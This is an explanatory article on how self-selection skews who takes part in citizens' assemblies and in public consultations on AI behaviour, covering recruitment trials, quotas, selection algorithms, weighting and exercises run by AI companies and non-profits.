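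The Glarus experiment can rank designs but can't predict turnout, because respondents had to choose one of two assemblies and could not decline both. Evidence on how much the stakes matter is also mixed. In the budgeting experiment, larger budgets made people more interested, but a Dutch experiment with 1,369 members of the public and 225 people who had just experienced a neighbourhood budget found no general effect. In *Participating for what and how?*, Basile, Olmastroni and colleagues (2023) designed a five-country experiment that varies payment, length, online format and decision-making power together, which would at least allow their effects to be compared on the same scale.

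### What happened when organisers changed the invitation

A few researchers have tested recruitment with real invitations. In 2023 Austria's statistics office sent 14,999 letters inviting people to one-day assemblies on how the country should handle future crises. In *Representative Personalities?*, Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues randomly assigned recipients to one of three versions of the letter. The standard version asked for ideas and solutions, another asked for people's experiences, and the "Voice" version said that views differ and that people who had rarely been heard should have a say.

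Bechtold and colleagues report that the Voice letter attracted about 17% more acceptances than the standard one, while the letter about experiences made little difference. If 30 people in 1,000 would normally accept, that means about five more. The margin of error runs from almost no gain to about 40%, and the estimate gives more weight to Austria's larger states. Another analysis of the same letters, apparently without this weighting, found a gain of only about 7%, and the true effect could easily be zero.

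How the letters affected who accepted is harder to work out. People with a *Matura*, the school-leaving certificate that qualifies Austrians for university, were more than twice as likely to accept as people without one. They made up 21% of those invited but, by a rough calculation, nearly two-fifths of those who accepted. Bechtold and colleagues had expected the Voice letter to increase acceptances most among less educated people, but report that it reduced them.

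That reported fall probably comes from how the data were analysed. The model seems to compare less educated people who received the Voice letter with everyone who received the standard letter, including better educated people, who accept more often whichever letter they get. A rough correction suggests that the Voice letter slightly raised acceptances in both groups, and more among people with a Matura. If so, it brought in more volunteers, but their education was no closer to that of the general population.

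The Voice letter did change the mix of members in another way. Bechtold and colleagues measured *locus of control*, how far people believe that their own actions determine what happens to them. On a five-point scale, assembly members averaged 3.95, compared with 3.50 in a survey of the general population. Members recruited by the Voice letter scored about 0.13 lower than those recruited by the standard letter, which closes roughly a quarter of the gap.

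Part of that gap may reflect age, since the population survey targeted people under 60 and the assemblies also had older members. Still, this trait could affect what an assembly recommends, because people who feel in control of their lives may worry less about decisions others make for them, including automated ones. Organisers rarely have official statistics on such traits, so they can't easily correct for them in the final draw.

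*Increasing and diversifying turnout in non-electoral participation* reports a larger British trial that tested several direct-mail messages on 29,008 households in a large city, partly to see whether they could reduce inequalities in who takes part. Every message significantly lowered participation, contrary to what the researchers had expected from research on elections. The trial concerned a local governance initiative, which may have differed from a citizens' assembly, and lower turnout doesn't in itself show that it became more unequal. But organisers shouldn't assume that a well-meant message is harmless.

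Most assemblies send too few invitations to show which of two letters gets more acceptances. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptances from 3% to 3.5%, an organiser would need to send about 20,000 copies of each letter. Southampton sent 8,000 in total. Organisations that recruit for many assemblies could test the same two letters in each and combine the results.

*Get out to Deliberate*, by Tabero, Khoban and colleagues, describes a trial of a more personal approach in Southampton. Nine canvassers tried to reach 1,224 households in the ten days before registration closed. They reminded people about the assembly, answered questions and asked why they were or weren't registering. The researchers randomly chose which clusters of invited addresses to canvass, so that they could compare sign-ups there with sign-ups elsewhere.

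The trial's published abstract reports that canvassing had no effect on the number or mix of sign-ups, although a conversation could address worries that a letter can't, such as the fear of not knowing enough. The trial could reliably detect only a large effect. At the assembly's overall rate, 1,224 households would produce about 31 sign-ups without canvassing. Canvassing would have had to raise that number by about half for the trial to detect the effect reliably, or by more if neighbours tend to respond alike.

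### Payment, childcare and travel costs

No known trial has randomised payment, childcare or travel costs when recruiting for a real citizens' assembly, even though organisers often defend these expenses as a way to include people who could not otherwise take part. Southampton gave each member £340 for attending all the sessions and also took travel and childcare costs into account. Its sign-up rate was no higher than that of the three Belgian assemblies, which paid nothing for people's time.

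Comparing assemblies can't show whether payment makes people more likely to accept an invitation, because assemblies also differ in other ways. *Participation in the Good Council* (Haselmayer, 2025) reports that 14.2% of invitees registered for an Austrian assembly that paid €1,200 a weekend, but its members also got to give away a €25 million inheritance.

The closest experiments paid people for tasks other than attending an assembly. *What Drives Gaps in Scientific Study Participation* describes a study that randomly assigned Chicago households an offer of $0, $100 or $500 to post back a blood sample for a COVID-19 antibody test. The analysis suggests that hesitancy is a key reason poor and minority households are underrepresented in such research. Posting a sample from home takes far less time than an assembly and involves no public speaking, so amounts that work for a blood test may not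 work for an assembly.

Payment can also affect what people do after they join. *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* placed 520 Americans in six private Reddit groups to discuss 20 political issues over four weeks. Paying people to comment narrowed the gap between those who posted a lot and those who posted little or nothing. Encouraging civility had no detectable effect. All 520 had already agreed to take part, so the experiment doesn't show whether payment changes who accepts an invitation.

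Organisers could test the effect of payment fairly simply by paying every member the same amount but mentioning it prominently in only half of the invitation letters, chosen at random. They could test childcare and travel costs the same way. An organiser recruiting a panel on AI could do this as easily as a city council could. If the prominent mention raised acceptances from 3% to 6%, about 750 letters of each version would probably be enough to detect the difference.

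Testing whether payment changes the mix of volunteers would take many more letters, because only the people who respond count. If payment raised the share of volunteers without a degree from 50% to 60%, detecting the change would take nearly 400 volunteers for each version of the letter, or about 13,000 letters of each at a 3% acceptance rate. A trial that shows a clear rise in sign-ups may therefore provide little evidence about whether they came from the people the organiser wanted to reach.

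### Lisbon's assembly, without quotas

The organisers of Lisbon's citizens' assembly did not correct for self-selection. They reserved no seats and did not use stratified selection, which balances demographic groups in the draw. Members were more likely to have white-collar jobs and more formal education, much like elected politicians, according to *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?*. In Southampton, where organisers selected members to reflect the city, young people and Black residents were slightly overrepresented.

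The contrast is consistent with quotas helping, but it doesn't measure their effect, since the two cities may have had very different volunteers. Comparing the volunteers for a single assembly with the members drawn from them would be more informative. Southampton's organisers could do this with the 201 people who registered.

A skewed membership may also reduce public support for an assembly. In 2022 a researcher asked 1,308 Irish residents to judge a hypothetical decision on a basic income that went against their own wishes. People considered the decision fairer if an assembly that closely mirrored the population had discussed it first. This gain fell by about half if university graduates were overrepresented by five percentage points, and disappeared if people with the opposite opinion on basic income were overrepresented by 20 points.

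The participants in that experiment read exactly how large the imbalance was, which the public seldom hears. Ireland's real assembly of 2016–2018 had too many graduates and too many middle- and upper-class members, but the Irish media gave this little attention.

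## How far can filtering shift the values that are collected, and can it be corrected?

Lisbon's citizens' assembly had too many white-collar members, but this skewed the assembly's views only if white-collar residents wanted something different from other residents. A short formula gives the size of the shift and helps show which corrections can work.

### The size of the shift

Suppose that each person in a population has a probability *p* of taking part and a view *y*, which is 1 if they favour a proposal and 0 if they don't. The expected number of participants is the sum of everyone's *p*, and the expected number of supporters among them is the sum of everyone's *p* × *y*. Dividing supporters by participants gives the support an organiser would find in the room. For a large group, this is very nearly:

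support in the room = true support + Cov(*p*, *y*) ÷ mean of *p*

Cov(*p*, *y*), the covariance, is the average of *p* × *y* minus the product of the averages of *p* and *y*. It is positive if supporters are more likely than opponents to take part, negative if they are less likely, and zero if both are equally likely. A filter unrelated to the view may still be unfair, but it doesn't bias the result.

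The formula does not include the number of participants. If an organiser doubled everyone's chance of taking part, the covariance and the mean would both double, and the error would stay the same. Bethlehem (2009), in *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?*, uses the formula to explain why a huge online survey can be less accurate than a small random one.

In an invented country of 100,000 adults, 60% belong to group A and 40% to group B. In group A, 40% support a strict AI rule, and in group B, 70% do, so true support is 52%. A consultation draws 5% of group A but only 1% of group B, perhaps because more people in group B work shifts. The organiser hears from 3,000 people in group A, of whom 1,200 favour the rule, and 400 in group B, of whom 280 do. Support among participants is therefore 1,480 out of 3,400, or 43.5%, even though most adults in the country support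 the rule. The formula gives the same shift of −8.5 percentage points, with a covariance of −0.00288 and a mean *p* of 0.034.

The usual margin of error for 3,400 answers is under two points, so the organiser would be confident in a wrong result. This happened on a much larger scale during the pandemic. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared three surveys with official counts of first COVID-19 vaccinations in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021). By May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week was 17 points too high, and a Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 was 14 points too high. A carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people was about four points out. Bradley and colleagues calculate that in April the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people. Some of the error may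 have come from people wrongly saying they had been vaccinated, but that would affect all three surveys.

Low turnout allows large errors but doesn't necessarily cause them. In 2006 about 170,000 people, or 1.3% of Dutch adults, completed an online survey on national problems. At that rate, every participant could be on the same side of a question that evenly splits the population. With 70% turnout, each side would have between 29% and 71% of participants. Actual errors are often much smaller than these limits. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) describes two American surveys, one with a 25% response rate and the other with 50%. Their results were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of 84 items and differed by four to eight percentage points on the other seven.

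Jabkowski, Kohler and Kołczyńska (2025), in *Against All Odds*, likewise found that falling response rates in 776 European surveys had not increased bias. But they measured bias using respondents' sex, which is weak evidence of whether the surveys had the right mix of opinions.

General surveys may also be a poor guide to consultations. Many people who decline a general survey don't know what it will ask, whereas an invitation to an assembly usually names the subject, which gives people with strong views more reason to accept. Campaigns can exploit an open process by mobilizing such people. Bethlehem reports that more than 90,000 people voted online for the Dutch book of the year in 2005, and 72% chose a new Bible translation that was not among the nominees, after Bible societies and Christian media campaigned for it.

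### What weighting can fix

Survey organisers often correct for uneven participation by *weighting*, or counting answers from under-represented groups more heavily so that each group's share of the result matches its share of the population. In the example, each answer from group B would count five times as much as one from group A, and support would return to 52%. Weighting makes the estimate somewhat less precise, because 40% of the result now depends on 400 people. The 3,400 weighted answers are about as informative as 1,900 unweighted ones.

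The correction works here because the people who took part were typical of their own group. Real surveys sometimes meet this condition. In 2005, women were more likely than men to answer an American survey on adult education, and weighting by sex corrected for this, according to the National Research Council.

But suppose that supporters of the rule in group B take part at half the rate of its opponents, perhaps because they distrust official consultations. Then only 54% of group B's participants favour the rule, compared with 70% of the whole group. Weighting gives the group its proper share of the total, but it can only scale the answers of those who took part. True support is 52% in every row of the table.

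| Who takes part | Support in the room | After weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at the same rate | 52% | 52% |
| Group A at 5%, group B at 1% | 43.5% | 52% |
| The same, with supporters in B at half the rate of opponents in B | 41.6% | 45.5% |
| The same, with supporters in both groups at half the rate of opponents | 28.4% | 36.5% |

Weighting can even increase the error. If supporters in group B took part at less than about 29% of its opponents' rate, group B's participants would be less favourable to the rule than group A's. Counting them more heavily would then move the result further from 52%. *How many federal employees are not satisfied?* (2025), a paper on a survey of US government staff, also warns that weighting can increase the error when the opinion being measured affects who responds.

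According to the National Research Council, Americans who volunteer are more likely to answer surveys, even compared with others in the same demographic group, so surveys overestimate volunteering and standard weighting can't correct it. Citizens' assemblies probably attract too many volunteers as well. The Census Bureau's vaccination survey was still off by 14 points after weighting by age, sex, education and race.

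To look for hidden differences, an organiser can ask a small random sample about attitudes as well as age and education, then weight the large survey to match. Bethlehem points out that the result is only about as precise as an estimate from the small sample, so the large survey adds little. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (2026) instead uses people's ratings of their interview as an indication of how willing they had been to take part. This works only if people who disliked the interview resemble those who refused one, which is plausible but hard to check.

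Weighting doesn't help at a summit, where nobody will give a delegate's speech extra weight to make up for how rarely people like her get visas. Citizens' assemblies can't easily use weights either, since each member has one vote. Their organisers have to correct for filtering earlier, when they choose the members.

### Choosing members with quotas

Selection quotas work like weighting done in advance, and they have the same limits. In the invented country, an assembly of 50 would reserve 30 seats for group A and 20 for group B. Average support among members would be 52% if the volunteers were typical of their groups, but 45.5% if supporters in group B volunteered at half the rate of its opponents.

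Quotas also give volunteers unequal chances. If 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates volunteer for ten seats, and each group must get five, a graduate has a 6% chance and a non-graduate 25%. The organiser can draw lots within each group when the quotas cover only one trait, but when they cover age, sex, education and region together, the groups overlap and it can be hard to find even one panel that meets them all.

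Older selection software added members one at a time and avoided choices that seemed likely to break a quota later. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, tested one such program on data from ten real assemblies and found that it usually gave some volunteers almost no chance of a seat. Their replacement, LEXIMIN, builds a collection of complete panels that each meet every quota. It assigns each panel a probability so that the lowest chance any volunteer has of a seat is as high as possible, then raises the second-lowest chance as far as it can, and so on. It adds panels until no further panel would make the chances fairer, then draws one at random using those probabilities.

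The largest pool in the data had 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, so the average chance of selection was 6.4%. The older program gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03% or less, while LEXIMIN gave everyone at least 2.6%. For a panel in Michigan, organisers converted the result into 1,000 numbered panels and chose one by drawing three digits in a live lottery, so that volunteers could check their own odds.

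LEXIMIN is fair to volunteers, but it can't help residents who never came forward. On any trait unrelated to the quotas, an even draw will tend to reproduce whatever imbalance the volunteers have. An earlier algorithm tried to correct for this by estimating how likely each volunteer had been to come forward, then giving the less likely ones better odds of selection. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, based these estimates on data about a real panel and a survey of the general population. But such estimates can use only measured traits, so two volunteers with the same recorded traits get the same odds even if one dreads public meetings and the other loves them.

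Later work addresses other weaknesses. Unequal chances of selection give people a reason to lie about their traits. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) explains that LEXIMIN is vulnerable to this because it raises the lowest chances without limiting the highest. Limiting only the highest chances leaves many volunteers with no chance, so the paper looks for a method that controls both. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) proposes a draw that is as random as the quotas allow. This is like drawing panels at random until one meets the quotas, but the algorithm uses a shortcut because repeated drawing would take far too long.

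Members also drop out, often just before the first meeting. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, looked at 25 American and Canadian assemblies. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities and people with little education or less permanent housing dropped out at higher rates. Organisers keep alternates to replace members who drop out, but they have to choose the alternates before they know who will leave.

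Suppose people under 30 hold 10 of 50 seats and each have a 30% chance of dropping out, compared with 10% for everyone else. The organiser should expect to lose three young members and four older ones, so about 43% of the alternates should be young. Choosing alternates by the original quotas would make only 20% of them young. Assos and colleagues use data from past assemblies to estimate each member's risk of dropping out, simulate many possible sets of dropouts and pick the alternates who best restore the quotas on average. In tests on real assemblies, their method restored the balance better than existing methods and needed fewer alternates. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) extends the idea to choosing a panel that can lose members and stay close to its quotas.

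### Austria's Good Council

Austria's Good Council for Redistribution shows how much self-selection can remain even when an organiser does nearly everything right. The heiress Marlene Engelhorn set up and funded the 2024 assembly to discuss the distribution of wealth, and let its members give away €25 million of her money. The organisers invited 10,000 randomly chosen residents and used the LEXIMIN algorithm to select 50 members, with quotas on nine characteristics. Members met in Salzburg over six weekends and were paid €1,200 for each, with childcare, interpretation and personal assistance for those who needed them.

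In *The Good Council*, Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues (2025) surveyed council members, unselected volunteers and a sample of the Austrian population. A lottery within quotas decided which volunteers became members, so comparing members with unselected volunteers shows the effect of serving on the council. The differences between unselected volunteers and the population sample show what kind of people volunteered.

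| | Population sample | Unselected volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Had a higher education | 15% | 47% |
| Called the distribution of wealth "very unfair" | 29% | 58% |
| Political activities in the past six months, as a share of five listed | 35% | 50% |
| Support for taxing wealth and inheritances (0 = neither, 1 = both) | 0.76 | 0.93 |

Volunteers had done roughly two and a half of the five political activities on average, which included signing a petition and going to a demonstration, compared with one and three-quarters for the public. Part of these gaps reflects differences in education and other background traits. When Disslbacher and colleagues adjusted for the traits used in the selection, including people's opinion on whether wealth was fairly distributed, the gap in support for the taxes fell from 0.17 to 0.11, and the gap in political activity fell from 15 points to 11. This suggests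 that perfect quotas on all those traits would have removed only a little over a third of the bias on taxes.

These figures are uncertain because only 305 of the 1,374 unselected volunteers agreed to join the study, and they were probably keener than the rest. The population sample was not truly random either, so it may have included too many politically active people, which would make the gaps look smaller than they are. The subject and the sponsor also affect who volunteers. People who saw nothing wrong with inherited wealth had little reason to spend six weekends on an heiress's project to redistribute it. An assembly on a less partisan question might attract a more typical group.

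The quotas worked well on the traits they covered. Of the 50 members, 18% had a higher education, compared with 16% of Austrian residents. If the volunteers in the study were typical, the quotas made a volunteer with only compulsory schooling about nine times as likely as a graduate to get a seat.

The quota on opinions about fairness also brought the members' average answer close to the public's. But of the 38 members included in the study's main results, 58% had called the distribution "very unfair", twice the share in the population sample. Members who thought it fairer seem to have been less likely to complete the survey, so the council may have been more typical of the public than these results suggest.

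Deliberation improved members' knowledge. Just over 40% correctly estimated the share of wealth that the richest 1% own, compared with about 15% of unselected volunteers. Members also came to agree on details, and by the end 87% wanted a wealth tax starting at €1 million and 77% wanted the same threshold for inheritances. The council's website had already presented that figure, so suggestion as well as argument may have contributed to the agreement. Both effects were still visible in a survey eight months later, though only 28 members answered it.

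The council did not measurably change how much members supported taxing wealth and inheritances, perhaps because support among volunteers was already high. Members still favoured these taxes more than the public did, probably mostly because of who had volunteered. The meetings did influence the threshold members preferred for taxing wealth. It is unknown whether a more typical group would have given the €25 million to different organisations.

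### Should a small assembly claim to represent the public?

Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*, argue that organisers should stop claiming that assemblies are representative. They support citizens' assemblies but want to justify them differently. Their simplest argument is that assemblies are too small to be reliably representative. The median assembly in an OECD database has 40 participants. If 60% of the public favours a policy, about one in 20 random samples of that size will show support below 45% or above 75%.

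In an assembly of 50 drawn from the invented country, chance alone could move support by 14 points either way, about twice the 6.5-point error that remained after quotas. In a survey of 100,000 people, chance would hardly matter, but the 6.5-point error would persist. Filters therefore matter most, relative to chance, in large exercises and in programmes that combine many small ones.

Members of an assembly also influence one another, so another group with the same starting opinions might reach a different decision. Spada and Peixoto say that a larger assembly would not solve this. An organiser would need several assemblies on the same question and a way to combine their results. Combining them would be difficult if each assembly wrote its own proposals. Spada and Peixoto knew of no case where anyone had done this.

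They are also sceptical of quotas, because an assembly would need at least 1,250 members to include one person from every combination of five age groups, five income groups, five levels of education, five regions and two sexes. An assembly of 50 therefore can't reflect every combination of traits, but this is a weaker argument against quotas themselves, which can still correct imbalances in single traits, as the Good Council's did for education. When those traits are related to people's views, the correction usually brings the assembly's views closer to the public's.

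Some organisers require about 80% of members to support a recommendation, and supporters of assemblies have started citing this rule to answer doubts about representativeness. If 80% of members agree, a majority of the public would still be in favour even if the vote overstated public support by almost 30 points. Spada and Peixoto reply that a high threshold favours the status quo and can block changes that most people want. The rule also can't make up for the absence of people whose arguments could have changed everyone's mind.

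Defenders of assemblies can answer that assemblies were never meant to match the public's existing opinions. Spada and Peixoto cite the political scientist James Fishkin for the view that an ideal assembly does not measure "raw" preferences. On this view, an assembly is valuable because it brings different people together, gives them good information and lets them reason about a problem. Research on group decisions gives some support to the idea that diverse groups can spot bad options and reduce bias, although badly designed discussions can do the opposite.

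If the aim is good reasoning, the exact share of members on each side matters less, but each important perspective still has to be present. Filtering can make a minority view much more likely to be missing. A view that 5% of people hold would be missing from about 8% of randomly drawn panels of 50. If the people who hold it volunteer at a fifth of the normal rate, it would be missing from about 59% of panels of 50 drawn from the volunteers. An organiser who wants good reasoning therefore has as much reason to worry about who stays away as one who wants an accurate count of views.

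An assembly with this aim can report the arguments that persuaded its members and the objections that remained, but it can't treat agreement among, say, 80% of members as evidence that most of the public would agree.

Spada and Peixoto prefer two more modest aims. One is to repair a known exclusion. In Vancouver, for example, a neighbourhood planning process had failed to recruit renters, so a citizens' assembly in 2014 made an effort to include them. The organiser of a panel on automated welfare decisions could likewise reserve seats for claimants. This approach requires only evidence of who was missing before, not a claim about the whole population.

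The other aim is to stop organised groups from taking over. The Obama White House once let people submit questions for the president online and vote on them. About 92,000 people submitted questions, and seven of the ten most popular budget questions were about legalising marijuana, after a campaign group encouraged its supporters to vote. Such a group can't easily pack an assembly whose organiser invites people at random, even if most of those invited decline.

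It is less clear that random invitations bring in more people whom politics usually excludes. Assemblies often look more inclusive than open meetings, but they tend to spend much more on recruitment. Spada and Peixoto found only one study that compared random and open invitations to similar processes, and in that study the two methods differed little in whom they included.

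## Whose values do public-input exercises on AI collect?

AI companies and non-profits now ask members of the public, mostly online, how AI systems should behave. Participants can answer without a visa or six free weekends, but they need a device, an internet connection and often an account with a survey firm or the AI company itself. Some exercises have also required them to read English or to have heard of generative AI.

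### How organisers find participants

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked 1,002 American adults to help write a *constitution*, a list of principles that guides a language model's training. A survey firm matched this group to the adult population by age, gender, income and region, but could not match it by race (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). The researchers screened out anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because people unfamiliar with it had given poor data in a pilot. They assumed that this would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. The other 42% may have wanted different things from AI.

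There is some evidence that people who have used chatbots hold different views about them from people who haven't. About 60% of participants in Meta's October 2023 online forum on chatbots had already used ChatGPT. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024), which ran the forum with Meta, found that where users and non-users differed, non-users were generally more cautious. For example, they were much less willing to let chatbots be offensive.

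Meta has held five of these Community Forums since 2022, three of them on generative AI or AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user). Polling firms help recruit a sample in each country. Participants get a device, an internet connection or childcare if they need it, which probably matters more in Nigeria than in Germany. They read briefing materials, talk in groups of eight to ten on a software-moderated video platform, question experts, and answer the same survey before and after. The 2025 forum also involved Cohere, DoorDash, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal, and more companies are due to join the next one in 2026, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*.

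OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries in 2025 to compare their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about a third of them lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people. Participants could explain their answers in their own language, but they had to read English. Those in Mexico or Japan were therefore probably more educated than most people there.

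The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues reach about 1,000 people at a time through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Banks (2025), in *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development*, a case study for Prolific, describes 30-minute sessions in seven languages. In regions where Prolific has few members, places are open to anyone from the region, first come, first served, which favours people who are often online. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *2024 Annual Report*, the first pilot cost 10 to 100 times less than in-person deliberative polls, which cost $1–2 million, and global assemblies, which cost over $10 million.

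Anthropic ran two much larger exercises in late 2025. For one week in December, it invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by a version of Claude, and 80,508 people took part, according to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. In November and December, the polling firm YouGov also surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for Anthropic, including people who never use AI. Anthropic (2026) calls this survey the Anthropic Public Record and plans to repeat it.

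| Exercise | People | Where | Who could take part | What they did | What the organiser did with the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 | US | Adults who had heard of generative AI | Voted on short statements and could add their own | Trained an experimental model |
| Meta forum, 2023 | 1,545 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, US | National samples | Discussed in groups, with surveys before and after | Published results and shared them with product teams |
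| Meta forum, 2024 | 887 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | National samples | The same | The same |
| Industry-Wide Forum, 2025 | 503 | India, US | National samples | The same | Published results and shared them with six companies |
| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | About 1,000 | 19 countries | People who read English | Ranked four replies to each of 5–20 prompts | Changed parts of the Model Spec |
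| Global Dialogues, since 2024 | About 1,000 a round | About 55–65 countries a round | Prolific members, in seven languages | Answered questions and voted on others' answers for about 30 minutes | Published the data for AI companies and researchers |
| Anthropic's interviews, 2025 | 80,508 | 159 countries | Claude users, in 70 languages | Talked to an AI interviewer | Published findings and planned more research |
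| Anthropic Public Record, 2025 | 51,993 | US | Members of YouGov's online panel | Answered a survey | Published findings alongside its policy proposals |

Participants' pay is harder to compare because OpenAI's and Meta's overviews don't give a rate. The academic project behind the PRISM dataset paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, or about £10.50. A flat rate is worth far more to a student in a low-wage country than to an office worker in London, so it probably affects who agrees to take part in each place.

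### How global is a global sample?

Banks calls the Global Dialogues sample "genuinely globally representative". Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, tested this on seven rounds. Hadfield works at the Collective Intelligence Project, so the organisation was checking its own work. For each group, such as women aged 26 to 35 in Kenya, they compared its share of the sample with its share of the world's population:

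score = 1 − ½ × (sum of the differences, ignoring plus and minus signs)

A score of 1 means a perfect match. If women make up half of a population but 70% of the sample, the shares of women and men each differ by 0.2, and the score is 0.8.

The Global Dialogues' representativeness scores averaged 0.99 for gender and 0.83 for continent, but only 0.34 when Hadfield and Konya divided people by country, gender and age together. The last score is low partly because 1,000 people can't fill 2,699 groups. Even an ideal sample of that size would score only about 0.79. The World Values Survey, which interviews tens of thousands of people per wave but in fewer countries, averaged about 0.2.

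Weighting uneven samples also makes their results less precise. An average round had 1,075 participants, but once Hadfield and Konya weighted them by country, gender and age, their answers were only about as informative as those of 189 people. When they weighted by country and urban or rural residence, the figure fell to about 96, because online surveys reach so few rural people.

Anthropic's interviews covered more than twice as many countries as a Global Dialogues round, but about 23,000 of the interviewees, or 29%, were in North America. Only about 2,000, or 2.5%, were in sub-Saharan Africa, which has roughly 15% of the world's people. Interviewees there were more positive about AI than those in North America. Anthropic suggests several explanations, including that its users tend to be early adopters. If Claude users are less typical of the population in Nigeria than in the United States,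 some of the regional difference may come from who has an account.

### Votes, rankings, discussions and interviews

A participant's answer also depends on the format. In Collective Constitutional AI, people used the online tool Polis to agree with, disagree with or pass on short statements. The organisers supplied the first 21. One was that the AI should protect free speech and not censor, even when faced with offensive content, and another was that it should not say racist or sexist things. Many people could agree with both, but their votes wouldn't show what they want the AI to do when a user asks for a racist joke.

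This may partly explain why people in that exercise agreed so much. Huang and colleagues scored how divided people were on each statement, from 0 for complete agreement to 1 for an even split, and the median was 0.25. A statement with 85% in favour, 10% against and 5% unsure would get that score. They conclude that participants broadly agreed on how chatbots should behave. But they acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model, and people are most likely to disagree about trade-offs.

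A participant in OpenAI's exercise who saw four replies to a request for a racist joke would have to rank one first, whatever they thought about free speech in general, but they could choose only among those four. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which compares people in five countries with a range of language models, finds that people's preferences vary far more than the models' default replies. If an organiser takes all four replies from similar models, participants who want something different cannot record that. OpenAI tried to avoid this by generating three of the four to reflect different opinions on how best to answer.

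PRISM shows that the same people can give different answers when they rate qualities in general and when they explain a particular choice. Participants first rated how much various qualities mattered to them in an AI, such as being factual or creative. They then talked to real models and explained why they had preferred one reply. Their ratings were only weakly correlated with the reasons they gave. Neither set of answers is necessarily wrong, since someone can sincerely value creativity and not need it in a conversation about tax.

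Group discussion records what people think after they have heard information and other views. At Meta's 2023 forum, ChatGPT users and non-users started with different views, which generally became more similar. The users' views might not have changed if the non-users had been absent. Discussion can therefore make the effect of a missing group harder to detect, because participants agree more by the end, including on points that the absent people would have disputed.

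The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* describes a round of Global Dialogues on AI agents that the Project developed with the Industry-Wide Forum. Where the Dialogues and the Forum asked people in the same country the same questions, comparing the answers could show how much difference a longer discussion makes.

In an open interview, people can raise subjects that the organizers didn't list, but the interviewer still affects what they say. Anthropic used an AI interviewer, and many interviewees began by saying that they wanted AI to make them more productive. When the interviewer asked what that would allow them to do, some said that they wanted more time with their families. Anthropic also used AI to analyze the answers, with Claude sorting them into categories by subject.

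Anthropic's two exercises, held within weeks of each other, found very different levels of concern about job losses. In the survey, 64% of Americans were worried about them, but in the interviews only about 25% of North Americans raised jobs or the economy as a concern. Part of the gap comes from the sample, since interviewees all used AI. But even among survey participants who used AI at work every day, 54% were worried about job losses, so most of the gap probably comes from the format. The survey showed people 20 possible harms and counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried", whereas interviewees had to think of the subject themselves, after talking about their hopes for AI.

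### Would different participants have picked a different model?

The survey also shows how much selecting participants by their AI use can affect results. Among people who didn't use AI at all, 70% worried about job losses, 16 points more than among people who used it daily at work. An exercise limited to those daily users would have underestimated the national figure by 10 points. Support for government involvement in AI varied less, at 74% among people who used AI every day both at work and at home and 71% among everyone else.

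In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tested whether the choice of participants would change which model people end up with. They recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific in late 2023. The sample included about 300 people each from Britain and the United States, roughly matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers asked each person to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two on their values and two on something controversial. Participants saw replies from up to four of 21 language models and scored each reply on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

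Kirk and colleagues then simulated small groups choosing a model. They drew each group at random, picked the model its members had rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited everyone else. Some groups had 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the representative sample. Others had 100 people who were all men, all white or all aged 45 and over. They repeated the draw many times to see what each way of choosing participants tends to produce.

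Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that suited the population badly. Groups of 100 American men also did worse for the US population than representative groups of 100, which were at least as likely to reach any given level of satisfaction. Drawing participants from only one group tended to make people outside it worse off.

When 100 white Americans chose, the population as a whole did slightly better than when 100 representative Americans chose, but non-white people did worse. One possible reason is that a group drawn only from the majority gives a less noisy estimate of what the majority likes. An organiser who checked only the average would conclude that the less diverse sample was better.

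No model suited most people. Americans shown the most widely chosen model beside three others would pick it 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Better sampling can avoid a poor choice, but more than half of people would still prefer another model on a given occasion. One response is to adapt models to individuals, which *PRISM-X* (2026) studies using the same data. However, personal settings can't resolve disputes about what a model may do to other people, such as whether it should help someone write targeted political messages.

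The models' rankings also changed by region. A small model from the French company Mistral rose seven places among participants from Africa, while one of Meta's fell seven places among those from Asia. Some of this may be chance, since Kirk and colleagues found that rankings based on samples of 100 people were noisy. The models date from 2023 and are now out of date, but an organiser could repeat the simulation with current ones.

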